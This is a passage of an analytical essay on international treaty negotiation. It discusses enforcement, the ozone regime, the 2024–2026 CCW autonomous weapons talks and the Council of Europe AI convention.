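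This example uses a discount factor of δ = 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. If a shallow treaty is worth 10 points a year and cheating gains 15, a two-year suspension is enough to deter cheating. If a deeper treaty is worth 30 points a year but cheating gains 150, the suspension has to last six years. Even permanent suspension takes away only 19 times the yearly benefit, so no suspension can deter cheating that gains more than that.

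In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of punishment could support a 5 percent cut, but no length of punishment could support a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

They then looked for deep treaties with little enforcement, beginning with US arms control agreements since 1945. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers when the United States had none under construction, and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. The second, in 1979, cut launchers but allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. A later treaty, START, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. That looks deep, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the treaty.

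Trade fits their theory better, because governments accepted stronger enforcement along with deeper commitments when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the old world trade agreement, the GATT, in 1995. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. WTO rulings take effect unless every member rejects them. The United States later weakened this system by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, which left the appeals body unable to work from late 2019.

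A shallow treaty can still be useful, as the 1963 "hot line" between Washington and Moscow was. Downs and colleagues chose prominent counterexamples rather than a representative sample, and they concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they show that no one can tell from a high compliance rate whether a treaty is working.

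### What treaties have measurably changed

Judging whether a treaty worked requires comparing what happened under it with an estimate of what would have happened without it. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), gathered studies that attempted this comparison. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations. About 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

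The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the researchers converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, z is 2. A cut of 1 percent with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points also gives a z of 2. Combining z-statistics can therefore show whether treaties tended to work, but is much less informative about how well they worked.

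*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Of the four design features compared in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned in advance to compare treaties by subject and by enforcement, which makes it less likely that they picked these comparisons because the results were striking.

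The harmful effects they report deserve more suspicion. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst apparent results, including increases in child labour. But nearly every country has joined that convention, which leaves few non-members for comparison. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* adds that the standards for reporting abuses have changed over time and biased the data. If monitors became stricter after a treaty, a country's record could look worse even though its conduct had not worsened.

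A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out an effect, because an average across a subject can hide one treaty that worked among several that failed. Researchers have also evaluated only a tiny fraction of the 250,000 or so treaties in existence. The result for enforcement is only a correlation, because governments that are already serious about a problem may be more willing to include sanctions and might have acted without them.

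*Enforcing International Labor Law with Trade Incentives* (2025) examined cases in which the United States made trade benefits conditional on respect for workers' rights. The best predictor of success was whether the other country was a US ally, judged by its UN votes, rather than how much it depended on the trade. Sanctions may therefore be least effective at enforcing agreements between rivals.

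This research suggests that a delegate should ask both whether a breach would be detected and what the other parties would do about it, since detection alone gives a determined violator little reason to stop.

### Do endgames make agreements hollow?

The argument against last-stage bargaining is that it tends to produce texts that change little. It has three premises. The first is that consensus favours the least willing state. The second is that chairs weaken the draft until that state accepts it, because people judge them by whether the conference adopts a text. The third is that when even this fails, chairs choose ambiguous wording that postpones the real dispute.

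The premise about consensus has good support. In the earlier model, the least willing state set the limit on what a chair could get adopted. Downs and colleagues cite the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution programme that other scholars had praised as a victory for scientific advice. They say governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and that pollution then increased. Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties from larger forums had weaker effects, and suggest that consensus bargaining may dilute these treaties. But large UN forums also handle different subjects from small economic ones, so forum size may not be the cause.

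Consensus can produce a strong text. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed by consensus with intrusive inspections because even the least willing state would accept them. The consensus rule also applies from the first day of a conference, so it can't explain why texts would get weaker on the last night in particular.

The premise that chairs give up substance for the sake of adoption is plausible but harder to check, and no researcher seems to have measured how often it happens. Adoption takes place in public while the chair is still in office, but an agreement's effects may take ten years to appear, so a chair who cares about her reputation has reason to value adoption too highly. Yet the presidents in New York and Antalya both let their main texts fail in 2026. A chair who weakens a draft can also lose the states that wanted a strong one, as happened in the plastics talks.

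Ambiguity postpones disputes, and several that the 2025 cyber report postponed came back within a year. Whether this makes an agreement hollow depends on who later decides what the words mean. The GATT let a country complain about any measure that took away benefits it could reasonably expect, even if no rule prohibited that measure. This standard was vague, but the GATT had panels to hear complaints and members willing to retaliate. The Glasgow climate text provided no panel to rule on which subsidies were "inefficient".

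Even if all three premises hold, the method may not be the cause of weak wording. Suppose a conference has 20 disputes. It settles 15 in the first week, 12 of them with strong wording, and leaves five for the last night, when only one gets strong wording. The share with strong wording falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, but the last five were probably left over because they were the hardest. If the chair had forced a decision on them in the first week, the conference might have settled none of them.

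A fair test would compare equally hard disputes settled early and late, which nobody has done on any scale. Comparing drafts of a single sentence helps a little. India's late change to the line on coal clearly weakened the Glasgow text, but the method did harm only if a stronger text could have passed that night.

Last-stage drafting is most likely to produce a hollow agreement when delegates haven't settled the treaty's central purpose and nobody will have authority to interpret the compromise. Rushed wording on a side issue does less damage when the treaty's main duties are already clear, so the endgame argument is too broad.

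### A weak text that grew

Defenders of weak agreements usually cite the negotiations to protect the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the layer. Governments began negotiating a treaty in 1982 but could not agree on controls for CFCs.

The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in spray cans, which several of them had already done. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and had already adopted a cap that left its companies room to grow. Each side was proposing a treaty that would require it to change little.

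The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. Its parties agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures". But the conference asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987 that included controls. Two months later, British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica.

Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN programme, met privately with the heads of the main delegations in April 1987 to work out a draft on the cuts. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol that September, after arguing into the final days over how the European Community would count towards the limits. The five tests show how much had changed in 30 months.

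| Test | Vienna, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct | Very little | A freeze on the main CFCs, then a cut by half by 1999 |
| Binding | Yes | Yes |
| Precise enough to break | Mostly not | Yes, with percentages and dates |
| Breaches detectable | Little to detect | Yearly national data on production and trade |
| States that matter | Most large producers, but not Japan | The US, Japan and Western Europe, but not China or India |

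Downs and colleagues doubted that even the Montreal Protocol was deep. They cited economists who thought it mostly codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and noted that most of the reductions came before ratification. But companies may have cut production early because they expected the treaty.

Later decisions under the Montreal Protocol also went much further. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and to set up a fund for developing countries. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The protocol has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Some of that would have happened anyway as substitutes became cheaper, but it is hard to believe that nearly every country would have stopped on its own. World Resources Institute's *Ramping Up Governance of the Global Environmental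 Commons* also counts the 2016 Kigali Amendment as a success. The amendment phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs.

It is unclear how much the Vienna Convention contributed to the later controls on CFCs. Governments might have agreed to controls without the convention, because the ozone hole was discovered over Antarctica and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed its position. But when news of the hole arrived, governments already had a forum, a mandate and a target date.

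### When a weak text gets in the way

Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and later talks failed too. In 2000 they set up the United Nations Forum on Forests, which Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, calls "a hollow entity deliberately deprived of decision-making powers". He argues that governments created it partly because of an international norm that they should deal with environmental problems together, and that they could satisfy this norm with an institution that did nothing.

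Dimitrov thinks empty institutions can do harm. He told the Ecopolitics Podcast that governments can point to them and say they have already set something up, which relieves the pressure for a real policy. If he is right, a hollow agreement can be worse than an open failure, because failure leaves campaigners and willing states free to demand something better.

The forum still exists. At its 21st session in May 2026, its secretariat said that progress towards the world's forest goals was too small and too slow to meet the 2030 deadline, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026). This slow progress doesn't prove that the forum blocked a treaty. Governments had failed to agree on one for years before the forum existed, so it may be a symptom of their unwillingness. They later negotiated payments for forest protection in the climate talks, so the forum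 did not stop the subject from moving elsewhere.

Even a text that blocks nothing takes up negotiators' time. Ministries have few people who can negotiate a treaty, and they can't work on another subject while preparing for, attending and reporting on meetings. Poirier and Hoffman warn that treaties may distract from more important initiatives, and conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. This seems too strong, since the same reasoning would have counted against the Vienna Convention, but it puts the burden of proof on those who say a weak text will improve.

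### What lets a weak text grow

A scheduled review helps because no government wants to reopen a treaty alone. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) argues that rebuilding an institution takes so much political effort that governments hold back until they expect others to act at the same time. A fixed date can create that expectation. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. But a date alone is not enough, as the failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty show.

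The ozone parties could also tighten limits without an amendment, which would bind only the states that ratified it. They can adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, and the change binds all parties. The 1987 version also required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1990 they replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developed and developing countries, so that neither group could outvote the other. In practice the parties have relied on consensus, but a state that holds out knows it could lose a vote.

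The climate convention has yearly meetings and regular reporting but no voting rule. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* describes governments trying for a decade and a half before Copenhagen to establish and extend a binding system of emission limits. Voting explains only part of the difference, because replacing a few families of chemicals is also much easier than replacing fossil fuels.

Shared measurement gives the parties a common basis for judging whether limits are too weak or someone is cheating. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels report to the parties on the state of the atmosphere and on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising even though declared production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese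 government acted against illegal producers.

These provisions would have helped little if states had gained nothing by joining. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and the fund paid developing countries' extra costs of switching. China and India joined after the parties agreed to create the fund. As substitutes improved, companies that sold them also had a reason to support stricter limits.

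Growth can be slow even when a treaty provides for it. The tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, followed the same plan of general duties first and detailed protocols later. Its first protocol, on illegal trade, was adopted in 2012 and did not enter into force until 2018. Laurens, in *Institutional Adaptation in Slow Motion*, studied how the UN convention on desertification acquired new features and concluded that a problem, a workable solution and political willingness had to come together at the right moment. Scheduling a review does not ensure that they will.

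## The autonomous weapons talks of 2024 to 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons saw the November 2026 conference as their best chance to start negotiations, because an expert group had just finished a text and most parties wanted to negotiate from it. The parties agreed on a new mandate at the conference, but only after removing almost all the wording that pointed to a treaty.

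### In den Bosch's rolling text

The parties had been discussing these weapons in detail since late 2016, according to Kommersant, and in 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles. In November 2023 they gave the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, 2026). These elements could become parts of an agreement, which might or might not be legally binding.

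Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. He introduced a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, as well as parts he rewrote while the group was meeting. He divided the text into "boxes" by subject. In September 2025, for example, he reissued the first box on a Wednesday and delegates debated it on Thursday. On Friday they turned to new wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

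The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) has five parts. The first describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The others cover existing law, prohibitions and human control, precautions before and during deployment, and responsibility for what the weapons do.

Much of this repeats rules states must already follow. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so forbidding them with an autonomous weapon adds little. The newer material lists ways to keep people in control. States would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. But the list begins with "should", so a state that ignored it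 would not be breaking a rule.

The December text contained only one pair of square brackets, compared with nearly 1,500 at the plastics talks in Geneva. That makes it look more settled than it was. A note at the top applied the usual rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

Support for using the text grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states made a joint statement at the September 2025 session. Campaigners count those states as ready to negotiate from the text, and by August 2026 their count had passed 70. After the group's last session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 states, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of its membership. A majority of that size could have opened negotiations in a forum that decides by vote.

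### What the experts took out

The group's last session began at the end of August 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one", but they did neither. On the evening of Friday, 4 September, in den Bosch suspended the meeting, stopped the clock and asked the parties to reconvene in another room at 7:30, according to a United Nations transcript. They finished in the early hours of Saturday. In a later speech, in den Bosch gave the date of adoption as 4 September (United Nations, 2026), presumably because he had stopped the clock.

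RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch lists other changes, which can be compared with the December text.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an autonomous weapon | Included | Kept |
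| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with the law | Kept |
| Weapons that can't comply with the law | Prohibited or restricted | Restrictions kept |
| Which law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | Design and development removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned by name | Removed |

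The last row looks odd because Human Rights Watch says the group removed four words that were not in the December text. A later draft must have added them, so the group improved the text in 2026 before weakening it that September.

The loss of "design and development" probably matters most. An officer can decide when to switch on a weapon, but she can't make it predictable if its designers did not. Removing traceability also makes it harder to work out why a weapon struck what it did. Losing the duty to have due regard for ethics probably matters less, because that duty would have been easy to satisfy. Narrowing the law to humanitarian law leaves out human rights law, which matters most when police or border guards use such weapons outside a war.

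Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industry, or require states to share source code or training data. Human Rights Watch thought the weakened report was still a good enough basis for negotiations.

### The proposal for a protocol

The review conference now had to decide what the group should do next. The CCW is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

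On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released a chair's text of the mandate. He proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) explains in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that his plan had five more days than the seven countries' plan but allowed an extra year. On 28 October, Schialer and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who would preside over the conference, began private consultations with delegations.

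On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

Many more states voted for that resolution than the 76 in the campaigners' count, but the vote committed them to less. The General Assembly includes states outside the CCW, and the resolution called for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote yes.

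Campaigners wanted more than Schialer was offering. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked for a one-year mandate. Løvold reports that Stop Killer Robots called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". The United States and Russia had previously said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

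### Russia blocks the agenda

On 12 and 13 November, before the conference began, two annual CCW meetings on older protocols ended without adopting their agendas because Russia had set conditions on when observers could speak. Russia wanted observers, which are organisations and states that may attend but are not parties, to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted any party to be able to stop them from speaking.

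Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, says Russia's target was the European Union, which had often used its time as an observer to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland replied that the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany and others thought the conditions would take power away from the conference president. The United States also objected to them, so it did not side with Russia on everything that month.

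Russia repeated this objection when the review conference opened on 16 November. It blocked the agenda, and formal proceedings stopped before noon. Thöni ordered informal consultations, and six hours later he was still trying to resolve what he called "our current procedural impasse", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. A Russian representative told him that he could count on Russia's full and constructive support.

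The talks continued informally behind closed doors for much of the week, with only a few public sessions. The CCW's whole annual meeting had also been held informally in 2023, because Russia objected to observers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls the result of that meeting another weak mandate.

Unlike blocking a proposal, blocking an agenda uses up time whether or not other states make concessions. It also gave Russia part of what it wanted, because observers who were kept out of the room could not criticise anyone there. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. The move also hurt states outside the convention, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at Thöni over their exclusion, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt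 deja aici"*, which cites the *Guardian*. The procedural dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how well the parties were carrying out the existing protocols.

Thöni had few alternatives. Patricia Espinosa could overrule Bolivia in Cancún because the climate agreement would work without Bolivia. But Russia develops the weapons under discussion, and the CCW has no practice of settling such disputes by a vote.

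### The last night

By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in brackets. They had also added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol", so his draft again resembled a compilation text.

On Friday afternoon, a new proposal appeared on the screen in the closed meeting. It called for a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules to follow "where appropriate". Many delegates did not know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of these changes. Its author, Magnus Løvold, works for Lex International, which funds and campaigns for a treaty.

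| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's proposal | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol" |
| Later that night | Negotiate | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" |
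| Later still | Negotiate | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

News agencies confirm parts of this sequence. AFP saw the draft with the "framework protocol" (Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*), and Reuters saw a draft with the same language about further rules. Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on 'killer robots'*. The wordings at 2:00 and 3:30 come from Løvold's account.

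Some changes strengthened the text. "Protocol" was clearer than "framework protocol", and the 2:00 a.m. version mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. But Russia objected to that mention and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone an hour and a half later.

The conference was due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. Russian and US delegates huddled around Thöni as the deadline approached, while Russia kept taking the floor with objections and small amendments (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*). Technicians then needed the hall for the opening of the world chess championship, so the delegates crowded into a smaller room upstairs. During what was meant to be a short break before midnight, they gathered tightly around the Russian representative. Diario Libre's *Se alarga la reunión de la ONU sobre "robots asesinos"* (2026) reports that 15 of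 them later talked quietly on a staircase. The conference ended shortly before five in the morning.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If this was true, the dispute over the verb was partly the kind of deadlock that a chair can break by giving delegates time to ask their capitals for new instructions. Delegates suspected his claim was a tactic. Moscow had had Schialer's text for four weeks, which was enough time to send different instructions if it wanted to.

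### Who opposed what

Reports disagree about how many governments opposed a treaty. On Friday a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans tried to reach consensus, but Løvold blames both countries.

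The *Guardian*'s account, as Antena 3 relays it, counts European and NATO states among those that supported or could accept a new protocol, but also names Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the opponents of binding law. Both can't be right without some qualification. According to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, France was trying to combine binding and non-binding measures, which may partly explain the confusion. China is just as hard to classify. It abstained in October but is on the list of states open to a protocol, and one French researcher described its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

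Consensus makes this uncertainty hard to remove, because a government with doubts about a treaty doesn't need to express them while Russia is objecting. It can even tell campaigners that it is on their side. If Russia had accepted a protocol on Friday night, other objectors might have come forward. At least one delegation was opposed, the one AFP's diplomat mentioned, but nobody knows how many others were.

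### The stated reasons of Russia and the United States

Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry told the conference that existing international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and does not need updating. He wanted the parties to agree on terms, study how the law applies and make sure people stay in control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's diplomatic academy, told Kommersant that Russia also fears new limits would cover highly automated weapons that armies already use. He thinks states should agree on what they are regulating before setting a date for a treaty.

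The worry about existing weapons has some basis. Some naval guns already fire automatically at incoming missiles, and the description in the December text seems broad enough to include them. The group had noted that it might exclude certain types of system later. A state could reasonably want to see those exclusions before accepting a binding treaty, though it could also settle them in negotiations, as states usually do with definitions.

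The argument that existing law is enough is weaker. If the proposed rules only repeated that law, a binding protocol would add little to Russia's obligations, and if they went further, existing law would not cover everything they do. Russia could reply that even a restatement can change the law by choosing one reading of it. That would be a reason to bargain over the wording, and discussing the topics Vorontsov himself listed would already involve much of that bargaining.

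Kozyulin also warned against repeating the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which he called a success on paper that changed little in practice. He did not mention that the treaty changed little partly because Russia never joined it.

Before the conference, a US State Department spokesman declined to comment on Schialer's proposal. Kozyulin says Washington wants states to apply existing law by testing weapons, reviewing their legality and setting procedures for their use, and that it proposed voluntary recommendations instead of a treaty. Kozyulin is an analyst in Moscow and not the best source on American motives, but Løvold also reports that the United States preferred guidelines. The United States also suggested a five-year timetable. Both governments, and Israel, argue that autonomy can make attacks more precise. That may be true of some weapons, and it is a better argument against banning all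 autonomous weapons than against restricting unpredictable ones.

### How people judged the result

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement" after more than ten years of discussion. Nakamitsu admitted that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), she said the path to a legally binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed". Over the next two years, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could recommend a binding protocol.

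The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments have agreed on treaties in 15 months.

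In InfoCom, a Greek outlet, a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse. Comparing the new mandate with those from 2021 and 2023 helps show how much changed. United Nations (2022) gives the 2021 wording.

| Year | What the parties told the expert group to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
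| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The verb in 2026 is the same as in 2021, but its object has changed from measures to parts of an instrument and then to an instrument. Thöni can fairly say that the group now has to produce a whole document, but campaigners can point out that the parties needed five years to get that far and still haven't decided whether the document will be binding.

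Delegates may also have fought too hard over the word "elaborate". In 2019, on a proposal by Russia, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee wrote a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, so losing "protocol" weakened the Geneva mandate more than losing "negotiate" did.

### Five tests of the mandate

A mandate can't directly change how armies behave, so the tests of substance apply to it only loosely. They can still show what the mandate commits states to and how useful the resulting instrument is likely to be.

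The mandate requires the parties only to keep meeting and working on a document. No state has to change a weapon, a procedure or a budget. Even the elements that the experts adopted in September would require little new conduct, because many of them restate existing law, and the most demanding measures in the December text were only recommendations.

The mandate creates no binding rules on weapons and leaves the legal status of the future instrument open. The group works by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a recommendation for a protocol, and either can block the protocol itself when the parties meet to decide.

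The mandate sets a precise two-year deadline but defines the task vaguely. A government could attend every session until 2028 and reject every draft, and it would still be hard to accuse it of breaking the mandate, because it could say that it had been elaborating an instrument by consensus.

Other delegations can see stalling, but breaches of a later agreement would be much harder to detect, because the same drone could attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. The December text provided for no inspections or reports to other parties. States would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, and sharing information about the reviews would be voluntary. Supporters have concentrated on making the rules binding, but a binding protocol on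 these lines would still depend on each army to review and investigate itself honestly.

One advantage of the mandate is that the United States, Russia, China and Israel, all parties to the CCW, will take part in the talks. Their presence is also why the mandate is so weak, and at least two of them would probably stay out of talks held elsewhere under a stronger one.

By these tests, the result is close to hollow for now. It compares badly even with the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, because the Geneva mandate sets a date but no clear goal, while the convention came with a request for a protocol containing controls and a target date for it.

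### Which device did what

In den Bosch's rolling text seems to have achieved the most. It gave governments one document to support or oppose, and over a year the number ready to negotiate from it rose by 34. The text was not the only cause, since campaigners were also lobbying and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East were making the subject more urgent. But a government can more easily say it is ready to negotiate when it has seen a draft.

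Russia and the United States did not accept binding rules in response to the chair's text. In one long session in September, they did to the text what they later did to the mandate over a week. This fits the earlier model, in which the least willing state limits what can be agreed by consensus, however well the chair drafts.

The text that Schialer wrote as chair had less effect. He released it early, which gave delegates the time they had lacked at the plastics talks, and he chose a timetable between the one-year deadline that the treaty's supporters wanted and the open-ended talks that its opponents wanted. Of his proposals, only the two-year period survived. But publishing the proposed mandate in October probably made the concessions easier to see, since everyone could compare it with the result.

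Thöni's closed consultations got the conference past the dispute over the agenda. Without them, it might have ended like the two meetings of the previous week. The consultations resembled proximity talks because much of the work took place in small private conversations, some around the chair. But the delegates were in the same room and could speak directly, and no report describes Thöni carrying offers between governments that refused to meet. Privacy may have made it easier for delegates to concede, although nearly all the concessions came from one side. It also made it easier for governments to hide behind Russia.

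The last stage of drafting produced the agreement. The phrase "an instrument" is constructively ambiguous, because Nakamitsu can read it as a possible treaty and Russia can read it as a set of guidelines. The parties have left the question for themselves to settle by consensus. Delegates had to choose these words close to or after four in the morning, when many had been working since the previous day.

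Tiredness probably doesn't explain why they chose such weak ones. Meyer had told reporters on Friday that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", and that no deal would be terrible for the world. Brazil was one of the seven countries that wanted a protocol within a year. Once a leading supporter of a treaty had said publicly that failure was unacceptable, Russia had good reason to wait for a better offer. Russia's behaviour on Monday suggested it would accept a failed conference.

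The European Union could refuse the Antalya climate pact that same weekend and still have the 36 other items governments had already agreed on. Supporters of a weapons treaty had no comparable fallback, because the expert group's mandate was expiring. If they had refused the last text, the CCW would have had no group working on the subject.

### Two more years or another forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to look for rules elsewhere. Groups of willing states have done this before, negotiating the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a parallel process of this kind. She said she would be very surprised if Russia and the United States agreed to any legal limits in the CCW.

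Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely that is. Suppose a government values a treaty that includes the main military powers at 100 points. It values a treaty without them at 40 points if work on it starts now, but at only 25 if it starts in 2028, because by then more armies will depend on the weapons. If p is the chance that the CCW produces a binding treaty by 2028, waiting is worth

100p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 75p.

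This is more than 40 if p is above 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show where Thöni and Løvold disagree. Someone who thinks the main powers might change their position should give the CCW its two years, while someone who agrees with Herlofson should leave it now.

Governments could also do both, attending the expert group while a smaller set of states worked on a treaty. This might make Russia and the United States negotiate more seriously in the CCW for fear of losing their influence over the rules. The earlier arms control cases showed that changing forums works best when supporters already have a complete text. Here they have the December 2025 rolling text, which is stronger than the report the experts adopted, but it would still need clauses on membership, entry into force and monitoring, and many of its "shoulds" would have to become duties.

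## Applying the devices to an agreement on frontier AI

Governments have negotiated several texts about AI outside the CCW. None of them limits how developers train or release frontier systems, but the negotiators had disputes that would recur in talks on such limits, especially over private companies.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, finished the first binding treaty on AI in 2024. Its AI committee negotiated the text over ten meetings in two years. China did not take part, but according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, 11 observer states did, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan.

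Thomas Schneider, a Swiss government official, chaired the talks. In July 2023, after delegates had gone through an earlier version once, he issued a new draft. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) explains that the draft combined provisions delegates had provisionally agreed on with his own proposals, which he marked. The marking was a useful addition to a rolling text because delegates could object to his proposals without reopening the provisions already agreed on.

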